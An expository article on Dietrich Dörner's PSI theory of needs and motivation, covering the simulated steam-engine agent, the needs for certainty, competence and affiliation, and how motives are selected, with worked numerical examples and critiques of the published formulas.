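# Dietrich Dörner's PSI theory of needs and motivation in artificial agents

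## How a bodily need becomes a goal

PSI theory is a psychological theory that traces the behaviour of people, and of artificial agents modelled on them, to a small set of built-in needs, such as the need for water. It treats thinking, feeling and acting as working together to keep those needs satisfied. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner developed it with his group at the University of Bamberg in Germany. The group also wrote it as a computer program that controls a simulated creature. Both the theory and the creature are named after the Greek letter Ψ. *PSI* (Dörner and Güss, 2013), a later account in English, lists five basic human needs.

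Academia Europaea's entry *Dietrich Dörner* lists him as director of the Institute for Theoretical Psychology at Bamberg from 1991 to 2005 and as a winner of the Leibniz Prize, Germany's leading research award, in 1986. His wish for a single theory came from his research on thinking and acting in complicated situations. In *Das Leben von Ψ* ("The Life of Ψ", 2001), the paper that sets out the theory most compactly, Dörner, Schaub and Detje point out that nobody works on a hard problem for long without getting annoyed at the missing answer or proud of a good idea. Someone who finds that the problem has no solution may give up on solving it and try to avoid looking foolish instead, so the motive changes in the middle of the thinking. They object that the "unified theory of cognition" that the computer scientist Allen Newell had called for unifies only cognition. Güss and Dörner (2017) made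 the same objection to a later proposal about the building blocks of human intelligence in *The importance of motivation and emotion for explaining human cognition*.

### A steam engine on an island

The 2001 paper explains the mind by building one, a method called synthetic psychology. It describes a simulated steam engine on wheels, with a boiler, a burner, turbines, one large eye and two pairs of nose-like organs, one pair for sensing moisture and the other for smelling oil. The choice of a steam engine is deliberate, because if the principles that keep an animal going can also make a steam engine look alive, they are probably not peculiar to animals.

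The engine, called Ψ, lives alone on an island of 45 places. Each place combines visible features, such as a wood or a single conifer, grass or flowers, and a pond or a cave. Ψ can move in eight compass directions, but some moves work only under certain conditions. For example, going east from a place with a tree and a puddle may succeed only if two tufts of grass are there too. After moving close to an object, Ψ can also take, sieve, suck, hammer or shake it.

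Three needs keep the machine in existence. It burns oil, which it gets from sunflowers and hazelnuts. It uses up water, which it finds in puddles. And it has to stay in one piece: falling rocks can damage its outer skin, and rough stretches can wear out its axle bearings. Dörner, Levi and colleagues, in *Der agentenorientierte, sozionische Ansatz mit PSI*, where the same agent goes by the name of James, add sulphur fumes that attack the pipes inside. Sensors register such damage, and the theory calls their signal pain. (The agent has needs for certainty, competence and affiliation too, but it could scrape by without them.)

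An engine that needed only oil could stay beside the sunflowers that supply it. Because it also needs water, it has to travel, and because some places are dangerous, it has to care about its route. The example is openly circular, since the engine moves to get water and fuel and needs water and fuel to move.

Detje's *Die Einführung eines Affiliationsbedürfnisses bei PSI* includes the settings file for one version of the program, in which the demand for fuel grows by 0.0004 per time step and the demand for water by 0.00046, each up to a maximum of 1. A drink from a puddle lowers the demand for water by 0.5, which offsets about 1,090 time steps of growth, and a sunflower lowers the demand for fuel by 0.4, which offsets 1,000. Damage increases in sudden jumps instead, for instance by 0.2 when the agent picks the wrong flowers.

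### From demand to motive

The group pictures each need as a tank of liquid with a mark on the wall, an image they credit to the ethologist Konrad Lorenz. The need is a variable, the liquid's level represents its value, and the mark is its set point. The image is nearly literal for water, while for physical integrity a full tank represents an undamaged machine.

The *demand* (in German, *Bedarf*) is the gap between the mark and the actual level. The *urge* (*Bedürfnis*) is the internal signal that a demand of a certain size exists. Detje defines the urge more strictly than the 2001 paper does, as arising only where automatic regulation has failed to close the gap. When a person's temperature drops, a demand arises and the person begins to shiver. If shivering isn't enough, an urge follows, and the person feels cold and wants a pullover. The steam engine cannot make its own water, so any significant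 shortage produces an urge.

Each need has its own *motivator*, a unit that accumulates the urge signals over time. It becomes more active the larger the gap is and the longer it has lasted. Dörner and colleagues give the rule in words, and it comes to this, with *d* for the size of the gap at each moment:

activity at time *t* = log (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₜ)

Detje's rate for water can illustrate the effect of the logarithm on an agent that starts with a full tank and finds nothing to drink. The paper doesn't specify a base for the logarithm, so this example uses base 10 to keep the arithmetic simple.

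| Steps without water | Demand | Sum of signals | Motivator's activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.046 | 2.3 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 0.23 | 58 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 230 | 2.36 |
| 2,000 | 0.92 | 920 | 2.96 |

Between step 1,000 and step 2,000, the demand doubles and the sum of signals quadruples, but the motivator's activity rises by only a quarter. The stated purpose of the rule is to keep activity within limits by making it rise steeply at first and then less and less. Without the logarithm, a long-lasting thirst would accumulate a total that no new need could match, however urgent.

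The published rule is a little rough. A logarithm slows growth but never stops it, so "within limits" overstates its effect. The logarithm is also negative for any sum below 1, which in this example covers the first 65 steps, so a working program must scale its signals or set a floor. More seriously, the paper gives no rule for clearing the sum after the agent drinks, and unless something clears it, past thirst keeps adding to the current need. These problems don't undermine the idea, but they do mean that the formula is a rough description of how thirst grows, not a measurement of it.

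An urge puts pressure on the agent but gives it no direction. A *consummatory act*, such as sucking up water, is the final act that satisfies the need and reduces the demand. A *goal* is the agent's memory image of a situation in which that act is possible, such as a place on the island where it can drink. Experience has linked this image to the motivator. A *negative goal* is the image of a situation in which a demand grew, and which the agent should avoid. A *motive* is an urge together with a goal. Only this combination can start an action, direct it and sustain it until the agent reaches the goal. Detje describes the motive as having two components, one for the kind and size of the imbalance and one for ways of removing it. Several motives usually compete to control what the agent does, and the theory has a separate rule for that competition.

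Detje justifies the theory's many terms by arguing that motivation psychologists who classify behaviour by its goals end up needing a separate motive for each of the many goals people have. A 1924 survey of the literature found 14,046 supposed instincts. PSI theory assumes only a few needs and lets people acquire any number of goals through experience. This approach works only if there is a believable account of how they acquire them.

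### How a puddle becomes a goal

Ψ keeps a running record, called the protocol, of what it perceives and does. Each entry links back to the one before it. Most of these links decay quickly, and most of the record is soon lost. But when an event coincides with a drop or rise in a demand, the program strengthens the entries that came immediately before. The surviving record consists of short, separate stretches of experience that led up to something good or bad.

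The agent wanders up to a place with a leafy tree, tufts of grass and a puddle. It approaches the water and sucks some up, and its demand for water falls. Its memory of the steps just before the drink grows stronger, and the image of the place becomes linked to the thirst motivator. When the agent is next thirsty, activity in that motivator brings back the image, and the place becomes a goal. A human example in the PSI literature is the sausage stand on the market square in Coburg, which someone who has once eaten their fill there will think of when hungry again.

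The program handles a rockfall in the same way. When stones hit the outer skin, the damage sensors fire and the demand for physical integrity jumps. The program then strengthens the preceding entries, as it did at the puddle, but this place becomes a negative goal because the demand rose instead of falling.

Two formulas determine how long any of this lasts. Let *s* be the strength of a link, between 0 and 1. Strengthening turns *s* into (√*s* + *V*)², and each unit of time without use turns it into √(*s*² − *Z*), where *V* and *Z* are constants, both 0.02 in the paper's examples. Stronger links gain more from each strengthening, so a link of 0.05 gains about 0.009 and a link of 0.15 gains about 0.016. They also lose less to decay. In one unit of time, a link of 0.9 loses 0.011, while a link of 0.2 loses 0.059. Since decay subtracts the same amount from *s*² each time, an unused link lasts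 *s*²/*Z* units, which is about 40 for the link of 0.9 and 2 for the link of 0.2. As a result, the agent almost never forgets routes it uses often, but it soon forgets a place it passed once where nothing happened.

The authors count forgetting as an advantage. It frees storage and sends the agent out to explore again, and it leaves holes in the remembered images, so that a half-forgotten puddle place will match other places that look roughly like it. The agent can then head for water where it has never drunk. It can also head for a place that merely resembles one where it has. (In the settings file that Detje prints, the forgetting rate is zero, so not every version of the agent pays this price or enjoys the benefit.)

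The learning rule has a weakness. It strengthens whatever came just before the change, whether or not it contributed to the change. If the agent shook a bush on its way to the puddle, the rule strengthens the shaking along with the walking. Repetition should correct most of this, since only the useful steps recur before every drink, but a goal learned from one visit may include a good deal that is irrelevant.

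### Looking for water

Once the thirst motive has control, the agent has to reach one of its goals. It tries three methods in a fixed order, starting with the one that takes the least effort, and moves to the next only when the previous one fails.

The agent first recalls situations that resemble the present one and follows the protocol forward from each to see whether any led to something like a goal. If it finds a complete route, it takes it. The search can fail because no such route was ever in memory, because the agent has forgotten it, or because the agent gives up early. It gives up sooner after a run of failures.

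The agent then plans, using small units of memory that each contain a condition, an action and an expected result. It picks an action that fits the present situation, treats the expected result as the new starting point, and picks another action, repeating this until it reaches a situation resembling a goal or runs out of memories. If it gets stuck, it returns to an earlier step and tries a different branch. Because the agent does this internally, using memories with many gaps, its plans can be wrong and are occasionally inventive.

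If planning fails too, what remains is trial and error, with a preference for actions the agent has not yet tried in that spot.

Dörner and colleagues narrate one such episode as if the agent were thinking aloud. The agent is thirsty and stands in the northern dunes. It remembers three places that would satisfy its need: a hazel wood, a megalithic tomb and a patch of steppe. It recalls a route to the hazel wood that goes north, then north-east, then south-west, but the first step north does not have the expected effect, so the route is useless. The agent then plans a new one. East would lead to another stretch of steppe, and going south-west from there would not help. South should lead to the southern wood, and west from there to the tomb. It tries south, but that does not work either, so it turns to trial and error. North-east does nothing. West brings it to the coast, where it starts again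 by searching its memory for a route to any of the three goals.

The thirst and the set of goals attached to it stay fixed throughout, while the routes to those goals change. The paper opens with an episode in which the agent is thirsty, has no plan left, and blunders into a place where stones fall from the rock face, even though it had stored that place in memory as one to avoid. A negative goal is therefore a reason to stay away, but enough pressure from another need can override it.

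### Thirst without a goal

An urge is different from a goal, and Ψ starts life with urges but no goals. Its tanks, sensors and motivators work from the first moment, and it can already suck up water, but its memory is empty. When its water runs low, the thirst motivator becomes active just as it would in an experienced agent, except that it is not yet linked to anything. The signal carries information about how short the water is, but not about the puddles that could supply it.

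Such an agent can only try one action after another. Dörner and colleagues show a run in a simplified world, with six-digit codes for situations and letters for actions. Thirst rises until about time step 100, when the agent has almost died from lack of water. It injures itself repeatedly and wanders almost aimlessly. Then it starts to find sources of water and fuel, and each find turns an urge into a motive. Much later, the same kind of agent responds to hunger with a sequence of six actions from memory, and to thirst with a sequence of eleven. Its needs are the same as before, but it has learned goals and the routes to them. An identical agent on a different island would have learned different goals and routes.

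The steam engine has organs for smelling moisture and oil, and according to the paper it can survive in any world whose patterns it can perceive and where it can smell both. A newborn agent that could follow a damp smell would have something like an inborn hint about where to go, as many young animals do. Yet in the paper's account of the first phase of life, the agent has only trial and error, and the smell organs play no part. The agent that nearly dies at step 100 therefore has no such hints, and a designer could presumably spare it some of the trouble by building a few in.

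When a newborn agent's empty memory yields no goal, the agent loses time. The theory also treats the failed recall itself as an uncertainty signal, which drains a different tank from the one that holds the water.

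## The needs for certainty, competence and affiliation

Dörner and colleagues class an agent's needs for water, fuel and an undamaged body as material, and add three informational needs, for certainty, competence and affiliation. For example, a thirsty newborn agent that remembers no place to drink lacks knowledge as well as water, and PSI theory treats that lack of knowledge as a matter for a separate need. Informational needs are satisfied by events, whereas thirst and hunger are satisfied by substances. Otherwise, informational needs work the same way as material ones, and each has its own tank and motivator.

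The designers expected the steam engine to survive better with these needs, because the needs for certainty and competence push it to learn about its surroundings and gain control over them. These needs do not require a body. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) keeps versions of all three in a design for software that converses with people.

### Certainty

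The need for certainty concerns prediction. A certainty signal is an event that confirms an expectation, and it adds a little liquid to the tank. An uncertainty signal is an event that violates an expectation, such as an action with a surprising result, and it drains a little. This holds whether or not the event is welcome. Someone gains certainty by throwing a stone into a pond and seeing rings spread across the water, or by dropping a bit of bread roll on a market square and watching a pigeon rush for it. A thunderstorm that soaks a walker also raises certainty if the walker saw the clouds gathering and expected it. Similarly, a steam engine that rolls into a known rockfall and is hit by a stone loses physical integrity but gains certainty.

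In *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits*, Bach applies the same rule in MicroPsi, a later computer architecture based on PSI theory. An agent in MicroPsi also gains certainty when it fully identifies an object or scene, and when it can foresee a long, unbranching sequence of events. Bach weights uncertainty signals by how much their object matters to the agent's needs. This seems a sensible addition, since a puddle that has unexpectedly dried up should count for more than a pebble of an unexpected shape.

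The 2001 paper stretches its own definition by counting ignorance as an important uncertainty signal. The agent is ignorant in this sense when it has a need but can recall no goal, or has a goal but doesn't know what to do in its present situation. No prediction has failed in either case, but the extension is useful because it makes a newborn agent start losing certainty at once, before it knows enough to make predictions that could turn out wrong. As it learns, confirmed expectations begin to outnumber the surprises and the certainty tank refills.

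Low certainty makes the agent investigate whatever it does not understand. It may watch the thing, or play with it by trying one action after another. It can also go over its own memories. In one printed run, the agent knows that the situation coded 101 000 satisfies its thirst, and it works through what it would do if that source failed. It half remembers another source as something like 001 001 (the correct code is 001 000). It considers a route but rejects it because it leads to a place where the agent would get hurt. Low certainty alone set off this search, while the water supply was still intact, and the search refreshes memories that would otherwise decay.

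### Competence

Competence concerns efficacy, the ability to satisfy needs and bring about effects. Efficiency signals fill its tank and inefficiency signals drain it. Satisfying any need is an efficiency signal, so a drink of water raises competence as well as reducing the demand for water. Any unsatisfied need drains competence a little for as long as it lasts, because the theory takes a lasting need as a sign that the agent's abilities are inadequate. Competence also sinks slowly by itself. Dörner and colleagues compare the level of competence to a running balance of pleasure and displeasure. In a later statement of the theory, *The Role of Motivation in Complex Problem Solving*, Güss, Burger and Dörner (2017) make the stronger claim that the need for competence becomes active whenever any other need does.

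An action can also raise competence merely by having an effect. In the paper's example, destroying a phone box produces an efficiency signal even though it satisfies no other need. Someone who tries to damage the phone box and fails receives an inefficiency signal, which increases the need for competence and so encourages further attempts. The theory can therefore explain vandalism without a separate drive to destroy things. Throwing a teacup at the wall also produces an efficiency signal, as does painting a picture or writing a computer program if the person knows that the task is difficult but manageable. Eating a piece of cake raises competence too, because satisfying an appetite is an efficiency signal.

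Certainty and competence often fall together, but they are different needs. A walker who predicts a storm perfectly but can do nothing to avoid getting soaked has certainty without competence. Güss and colleagues illustrate the difference with a participant who thinks aloud while directing fire engines and helicopters in a computer simulation of forest fires. They take the participant's attempts to work out how the helicopters collect water as evidence of both needs, since the participant wants to predict the system and to control it. They see the need for competence in the participant's anger about the "water thing" when the fires keep burning. They also find signs of Abraham Maslow's needs for safety and esteem and David McClelland's need for achievement in the same short transcript, so it illustrates PSI theory's distinction but gives little reason to prefer it to Maslow's or McClelland's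 account.

PSI theory uses a single tank to represent several kinds of competence. Domeier, Sachse and Schäfer (2018), in *Motivational Reasons for Biased Decisions*, distinguish competence at a specific task, competence at coping with the environment in general, and the ability to have an effect. Self-determination theory, another psychological theory of motivation, also includes a need for competence, and *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (2025) considers four facets of it: having effects, using skills, performing tasks well and growing in capacity. It suggests that these facets may need different formal models. In PSI theory, learning a skill and breaking a teacup can both raise the level of the same tank. This is a crude way to measure ability, but it explains why people who are failing at one thing so often turn to something unrelated.

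### The overshoot

When a signal arrives, the level of certainty or competence first overshoots and then moves partly back. For example, if certainty is 0.9 and an uncertainty signal of strength 0.1 arrives, certainty falls to 0.7 and then rises to 0.8. The lasting change is 0.1, equal to the signal's strength, and the program reverses the other 0.1 of the fall.

The overshoot serves to redirect attention. A sharp fall in certainty sharply raises activation, the agent's general readiness to act. The agent then usually drops its current intention for a while and turns towards whatever has happened, a response Ivan Pavlov called an orienting reaction. To an observer, the agent would seem frightened.

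The program measures change in certainty as well as its level. If ten signals of 0.01 arrive, and the level settles after each one, certainty again ends at 0.8 but never falls below 0.79, whereas the single signal of 0.1 takes it to 0.7. Without the overshoot, a sudden shock would leave the agent in exactly the same state as a slow accumulation of small surprises. The overshoot makes the shock interrupt what the agent is doing, which the small surprises mostly do not.

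### Exploration or flight

As an agent's certainty falls, it interrupts what it is doing more often to check its surroundings. This is reasonable, since it cannot predict what might turn up. If certainty gets very low, though, checking takes up almost all of the agent's time and leaves little consistent behaviour.

An uncertain agent tends to explore if its competence is still fairly high, but becomes more likely to flee if its competence is low. In the extreme case, it retreats to places where it knows what happens and avoids the rest of the world. A milder kind of flight is the refusal of information, in which the agent stops looking at the parts of the world that have proved unpredictable. Bach has a similar rule in MicroPsi, where high uncertainty leads to exploration unless the agent has little competence at exploring.

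Flight can also restore certainty, which makes it tempting. An agent that looks away from a confusing place receives no more surprises from it, and in a familiar place nearly everything confirms its expectations. The certainty tank fills, probably with less risk of injury than exploration would bring. But the agent has learned nothing about the place it left, so its certainty lasts only while it avoids that place. If the nearest water is there, thirst will eventually force it to go back.

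Dörner and colleagues describe what happens when an obstacle blocks the agent's way to water. The obstacle lowers certainty because it is unexpected, and competence because it is hard to remove. An agent with very high competence stays calm and examines it. One with moderate competence attacks it rather blindly, because high activation makes its comparisons between situations less precise. One with low competence flees, or approaches hesitantly and watches. The reaction can also change. A failed attack may end in flight and resignation, while an agent that has watched for long enough may discover that it can deal with the obstacle and attack. A long run of uncertainty signals also lowers competence, so an agent can start by exploring an obstacle and end by fleeing from it.

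The theory is less clear about how low competence affects planning. In the 2001 paper, the agent becomes cautious and plans for longer because it does not trust its ability to act. In *Should successful agents have Emotions?*, by contrast, Dörner and Starker write that a sudden loss of competence leads to rough planning and swift, risky action, which they identify with anger. The two descriptions are compatible if a sudden fall produces haste and a persistently low level produces hesitation. The overshoot would help explain this, since it briefly makes a sudden fall larger. Neither paper specifies how long the haste lasts or when hesitation takes over, so it is hard to predict what a particular agent will do after a particular failure.

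### The double role of competence

A low level of competence gives the agent a reason to act, because only efficiency signals will raise it. But the level is also the agent's estimate of its own ability, and a low estimate implies that acting will probably fail. Dörner and Starker account for both effects when they advise that an organism with low competence should avoid problems that are too difficult and seek efficiency signals by trying to master problems it could not master before. It can do both only if there are problems of intermediate difficulty.

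According to the 2001 paper, low competence sends the agent out on adventures as long as it is not too low. A simple calculation shows how such a middle range could arise. Suppose that competence has a set point of 1, that the urge equals the gap below it, and that the agent's expectation of success equals its current competence. Multiplying urge by expected success gives a motive strength of 0.09 when competence is 0.9, 0.25 when it is 0.5, and 0.09 again when it is 0.1. The agent at 0.1 has nine times the urge of the agent at 0.9, but its motive is no stronger because its expectation of success is one ninth as high. The later social simulation in *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* (Volkmer and Alsabah, 2022) also lets competence affect expected success, but uses a more elaborate formula.

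Low competence seems to perpetuate itself. An agent with very little competence attempts little, so it receives few efficiency signals while its competence tank keeps leaking. It needs small successes that are almost guaranteed. Domeier and colleagues give the example of a student who is struggling with a research paper, receives repeated inefficiency signals, and gets up to wash the dishes. Washing the dishes raises the student's competence because it has an effect, but the paper is no closer to being finished and there is less time to write it.

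The double role can therefore explain procrastination, and perhaps other errors. In *Komplexitätsmanagement als Kompetenzmanagement*, a Bamberg dissertation that Dörner examined, Meck (2013) argues that many of the errors people make with complex problems come from how they regulate their sense of competence. For example, they shield themselves from inefficiency signals or retreat into refuges, which protects the level in the competence tank but does nothing about the problem. An agent that must keep a measure of its ability near a set point can do so by becoming more able or by avoiding evidence that it is not, and the theory contains no general rule that favours becoming more able.

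How easily an agent gets into this state depends on its settings. According to Dörner and colleagues, an agent that loses a lot of competence with each failure soon becomes discouraged and is more inclined to flee. If it also gains a lot with each success, it swings between elation and despair. An agent with large gains and small losses is little affected by failure and keeps trying. Bach models neuroticism similarly, with fast decay and large losses of both competence and certainty. Güss and colleagues add that people's set points differ, so the same level may trouble one person and not another.

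### Affiliation

The need for affiliation is a need for social contact, and legitimacy signals satisfy it. Dörner and colleagues take the term from Kenneth Boulding, who also called them "ok signals", because they indicate that an individual is acceptable to the group. Smiles and caresses are such signals for human beings, and people learn many others. A group's clothes, hairstyles and manners can become legitimacy signals for its members. The paper's example is a punk who feels good on seeing someone else with a mohawk. People usually want such a signal without being aware that it shows conformity with the group's norms.

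Affiliation also affects competence. Someone who knows they are liked can expect help if they need it, so a legitimacy signal indirectly raises competence. A person who has just failed at something may therefore look for company.

In a single sentence, the paper attributes altruism to the need for affiliation, which will produce altruistic behaviour if an agent can obtain legitimacy signals only by satisfying the needs of others. The learning mechanism that links a puddle to thirst would then turn situations in which the agent can help someone into goals. Bach points out the practical advantage that a group can often secure cooperation with social rewards alone, without giving food or other goods in return, and can discourage antisocial behaviour without doing material harm to the offender.

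Whether the need for affiliation leads agents to help each other depends on what their group approves of. The need is only for acceptance, so if a group approves of a certain haircut, or of attacking outsiders, its members will get the haircut or attack outsiders. Where they can win approval easily, they have little reason to do anything as demanding as feeding someone else. The argument also covers only behaviour. An agent that helps in order to satisfy its own need for affiliation acts altruistically, though many people would reserve the word for someone who cares about the other's hunger. The argument also seems to leave out help that nobody sees. Bach's MicroPsi has a further need that might cover this case, "internal legitimacy" or honour, which the agent satisfies by following norms it has adopted as its own.

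The agent in the 2001 paper cannot be used to test these claims about affiliation because it lives alone on an island, with nobody to smile at it and nobody to help. Dörner and colleagues leave the subject to another article.

### The phases of the agent's life

The paper does report what happens to certainty and competence over time. In the simplified world of six-digit codes, the program also prints remarks, which its authors wrote in advance and attached to particular internal states. They insist that the remarks reflect what is happening in the program, so the agent prints that it does not know what to do next only when it has found nothing in its memory.

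During the exploration phase, the agent proceeds by trial and error and nearly dies of thirst. It sometimes tries the same action twice because it has forgotten the first attempt. Activation rises in this period. Certainty and competence both fall steeply, as expected, because few of the agent's actions have a predictable result and its needs remain unsatisfied for a long time.

The planning phase begins when the agent has enough memories to combine into new routes. In the printed example, it is thirsty and wants to reach 101 000. It carries out a remembered sequence, but the last action has no effect, and neither do the next two it tries. It then prints that the task is too hard and that it can't manage it. Dörner and colleagues maintain that it feels helpless. The program demonstrably contains a competence level that has dropped after repeated failure, and the remark accurately reflects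 that level. The agent then finds an action that works and starts to plan. One sequence would take it to 111 000, where it would get hurt, so it goes back a few steps and tries a different branch. This brings it to a situation that resembles its goal, and two more actions bring it to the water.

By the routine phase, the agent has joined its successful actions into long sequences that it can carry out without planning. It shuttles between a place with fuel and a place with water, avoids dangerous situations, and rests for long periods. Certainty is high because everything happens as expected, but competence slowly declines. The proposed explanation is that the gain in competence depends on the size of the satisfaction, and an agent that never gets very thirsty gets little satisfaction from drinking.

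The explanation is incomplete. If each drink raised competence in proportion to its size, an agent that drank small amounts early and often would gain as much in the long run as one that waited until it was desperate. It would also spend less time with unsatisfied needs draining the tank, and its successful actions along the way ought to count as efficiency signals too. For competence to fall, either the tank must leak faster than these small gains can refill it, or large satisfactions must count for disproportionately more than small ones. The paper mentions the leak but gives no formula for the gains, so it is unclear which of these contributes more to the fall.

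In either case, a well-supplied agent with nothing to fear goes looking for adventure. It prints that it is bored and uses action G where it would normally use M, which takes it somewhere painful. It then considers action E, but sees that E would lead back to its usual route and looks for something else to try. The agent already understands its surroundings well enough and gives up some of that certainty for the chance of new successes, whereas low certainty would have made it investigate some particular thing it did not understand.

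Without this fall in competence, the agent would have no reason to leave its routine once it could meet all its other needs. As long as the world stays the same, its excursions lead mainly to injuries. They become useful when a water source dries up or a safe path becomes dangerous, because an agent that has explored may already know another way to get water.

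## How one motive is chosen and kept

Ψ can drive in only one direction at a time, so when it is thirsty, low on oil and bored, it must choose which need to address first. A motive selector compares the active motivators and lets one of them control action.

### Urge strength times expected success

The selector follows what psychologists call the expectancy-times-value principle. The value is the strength of the urge, and the expectancy is the agent's estimate of its chance of reaching the consummatory act. In the simplest case, Dörner and colleagues multiply the two, and the motive with the largest product takes control:

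motive strength = urge strength × expected success

In PSI theory, a motive's strength is the strength of the need multiplied by the chance of satisfying it. Need strength counts because satisfying a strong need benefits the agent more than satisfying a weak one. The chance of success counts because it makes more sense to pursue a goal within reach than one that is hardly attainable at the moment. A thirst of 0.6 with a 30% chance of finding water gives a motive strength of 0.18, while a hunger of 0.4 with a 50% chance of finding oil gives 0.20, so the agent goes for oil first. It goes for water later, when its thirst has grown or it happens to be nearer a puddle.

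Multiplying by expected success causes a problem when that value is zero. A newborn agent knows of nowhere to drink, so on a strict reading its expected success is zero and its thirst could never take control, however empty the tank. Yet the newborn agent does look for water, so expected success must have a minimum above zero. Dörner and colleagues promise to explain how the agent computes expected success, but they never do. They do mention that a highly activated agent makes rough plans and overestimates their chances. If the selector uses the same estimates, high activation also inflates the strength of the motive behind the plan.

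The principle is older than PSI theory. *Prefrontal Cortex Motivated Cognitive Architecture for Multiple Robots* (2014) traces it to Kurt Lewin and his colleagues, who added the value of success to the value of failure, each weighted by its probability. John Atkinson later split value into the strength of a person's motive and the size of the incentive. Both formulas include failure, usually as a negative amount, but Dörner's product omits it. If success is worth 0.5 with a probability of 0.6, the product is 0.3 whatever the consequences of failure. In Lewin's formula, a failure worth −0.5 would reduce the total to 0.1. Ψ avoids places where it has suffered damage, but it does so while planning a route, after the selector has chosen the motive.

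One of two refinements the 2001 paper leaves open is to weight the needs, for instance by making existential needs count for more than informational ones. Suppose an agent has a gap of 0.5 in both fuel and certainty, with a 40% chance of finding fuel and an 80% chance of learning something. Without weights, certainty wins by 0.4 to 0.2, and fuel would win only with a weight above 2. Since there is nearly always something to explore and fuel may be far away, an unweighted agent could easily explore too much.

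The other option is to count how long a gap has lasted. A gap of 0.1 that has lasted 100 time steps adds up to 10, while a gap of 0.5 that has lasted 10 steps adds up to 5, so the smaller, older gap would win. Oddly, the theory treats duration as optional here, although the motivators' logarithmic sums already count it. Taking the logarithm shifts much of the decision from the strength of a need to the chance of satisfying it. If two needs have accumulated 1,000 and 100, their base-10 logarithms are 3 and 2, and the weaker need wins once its chance of success is more than one and a half times as good. With the raw sums, its chance would have to be more than ten times as good.

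### Maslow's order and McClelland's dominant motive

In Maslow's hierarchy, a person has to satisfy hunger and the other basic needs before the higher ones, such as esteem, can motivate anything. McClelland's needs for power, affiliation and achievement develop through experience in a particular culture, and one of them often becomes a person's main driving force, almost like a personality trait. Güss and colleagues consider both theories less flexible than PSI theory, in which any need can become dominant if its product is the largest. Their comparison table gives PSI theory a plus for the adaptability of its needs and the other two a minus. (Dörner was one of the three people who awarded these marks.)

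Suppose someone is hungry late at night, the shops have closed, and a friend rings the doorbell. Under the expectancy-times-value rule, the person can choose company over food, because the chance of company is close to 1 and the chance of food is close to 0. Under a fixed order that ranks hunger above company, they would pursue food until they had eaten.

The contrast fades once the rule has weights and personal settings. A very heavy weight on hunger brings the agent close to Maslow's order. If its affiliation tank leaks quickly, the agent constantly looks for company, much like a person with a dominant affiliation motive. Weights are still less strict than ranks, because a large enough gap in a lightly weighted need can outweigh a small gap in a heavily weighted one. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), a proposal for general AI, corrects its own assumption that needs follow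 Maslow's order and adopts the MicroPsi version, in which all needs act at once with individual weights.

### The rule in equations

Volkmer and Alsabah published a complete set of equations for a modified PSI model. Their agents live on a map of hexagons and have five needs: pain avoidance, energy, affiliation, certainty and competence. The agents choose among ready-made action plans, such as exploring, searching for food, healing another agent or attacking one, so Volkmer and Alsabah define a motive as a need plus an action plan. Dörner defines it as an urge plus a goal.

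Each tank leaks a fixed amount per time step, and the gap below the set point, multiplied by a weight, gives the strength of the need:

level now = level one step ago − leak

weighted need = max(0, set point − level) × weight

The weight is 3 for pain avoidance, 2 for energy and 1 for each of the other needs. Most leaks are about 0.005 per step, so a tank at 0.8 would be empty after about 160 steps. The pain avoidance tank does not leak, and only events such as injuries drain it.

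For each action plan, the agent then multiplies every weighted need by the satisfaction it expects the plan to bring to that need, and adds up the results:

preliminary strength = sum of (weighted need × expected satisfaction)

The sum runs over all the needs, so the competitors are plans, and a plan gets credit for each need it serves. Mikeda and Goertzel sketch a research assistant that similarly prefers actions serving several needs. When a user's request is vague, it asks a clarifying question before searching, because the question serves its needs for certainty, competence and legitimacy together.

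Two more quantities complete the calculation:

competence factor = ½ × competence level + ½ × plan's probability of success

motive strength = (preliminary strength + urgency) × competence factor

Urgency is a bonus for what the situation currently offers, such as food lying nearby. The competence factor replaces Dörner's expected success. It averages the agent's general confidence with its record on the plan at hand, so it stays above zero even after the plan has failed repeatedly, as long as the agent has some general confidence left. Every new plan also starts with a success probability of 1, and together these two choices avoid the newborn agent's problem.

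### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, but the weights, equations and threshold come from the simulation. All set points are 1. The agent's energy is 0.6, its certainty 0.3 and its competence 0.5, while pain avoidance and affiliation are at their set points. To simplify the arithmetic, each plan serves only one need and nothing is urgent.

| | Foraging | Exploring |
|---|---|---|
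| Weighted need | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 |
| Expected satisfaction | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Preliminary strength | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Probability of success | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Competence factor | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Motive strength | 0.180 | 0.196 |

Foraging addresses the stronger need and promises more satisfaction, but exploring wins because it is much more likely to succeed. If the agent's competence were 1 instead of 0.5, foraging would win, scoring 0.280 to exploring's 0.266. Averaging therefore makes a confident agent more willing to try the doubtful plan, and foraging overtakes exploring at a competence of about 0.77. General competence plays the same role in Bach's MicroPsi, where a running average of past successes and failures determines how much risk the agent takes.

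The agent switches motives only when a rival's score beats the current one's by more than a selection threshold, which Volkmer and Alsabah set at 0.02. Exploring leads foraging by only 0.016, so an agent already doing either one carries on. Two agents in the same state can therefore act differently, depending on what each was doing before.

Suppose the exploring agent sees food, which gives foraging an urgency of 0.1. Foraging's strength rises to (0.40 + 0.1) × 0.45 = 0.225. This exceeds the required score of 0.196 + 0.02 = 0.216, so the agent goes for the food. With an urgency of 0.08, foraging would only have equaled the required score, and the agent would have kept exploring.

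### Too easily distracted, too stubborn

Without a threshold, an agent can waste time switching between motives. In the example, the foraging agent would turn to exploring at once. If it then learned enough to raise its certainty from 0.3 to 0.36, and nothing else changed, the exploring motive would fall below 0.180 and the agent would turn back towards the food. With the threshold, an exploring agent continues until its certainty reaches about 0.43. The threshold helps more when the agent has to travel between two places, because each switch means another journey. Volkmer and Alsabah call this repeated switching "fluttering" and found that a threshold of 0.02 was enough to prevent it.

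A threshold that is too high is more dangerous. At 0.3, foraging would have to exceed 0.496 to interrupt exploring. Even with an empty energy tank, foraging reaches only 0.450 in this example, so the agent would keep exploring while it starved, at least until exploring had satisfied some of its need for certainty or the damage from starvation had strengthened another motive. Rohlfshagen and Bryson's *Flexible Latching* describes the general problem as a balance between responsiveness and persistence. A fixed threshold balances them crudely, because the right amount of persistence depends on what might interrupt the agent.

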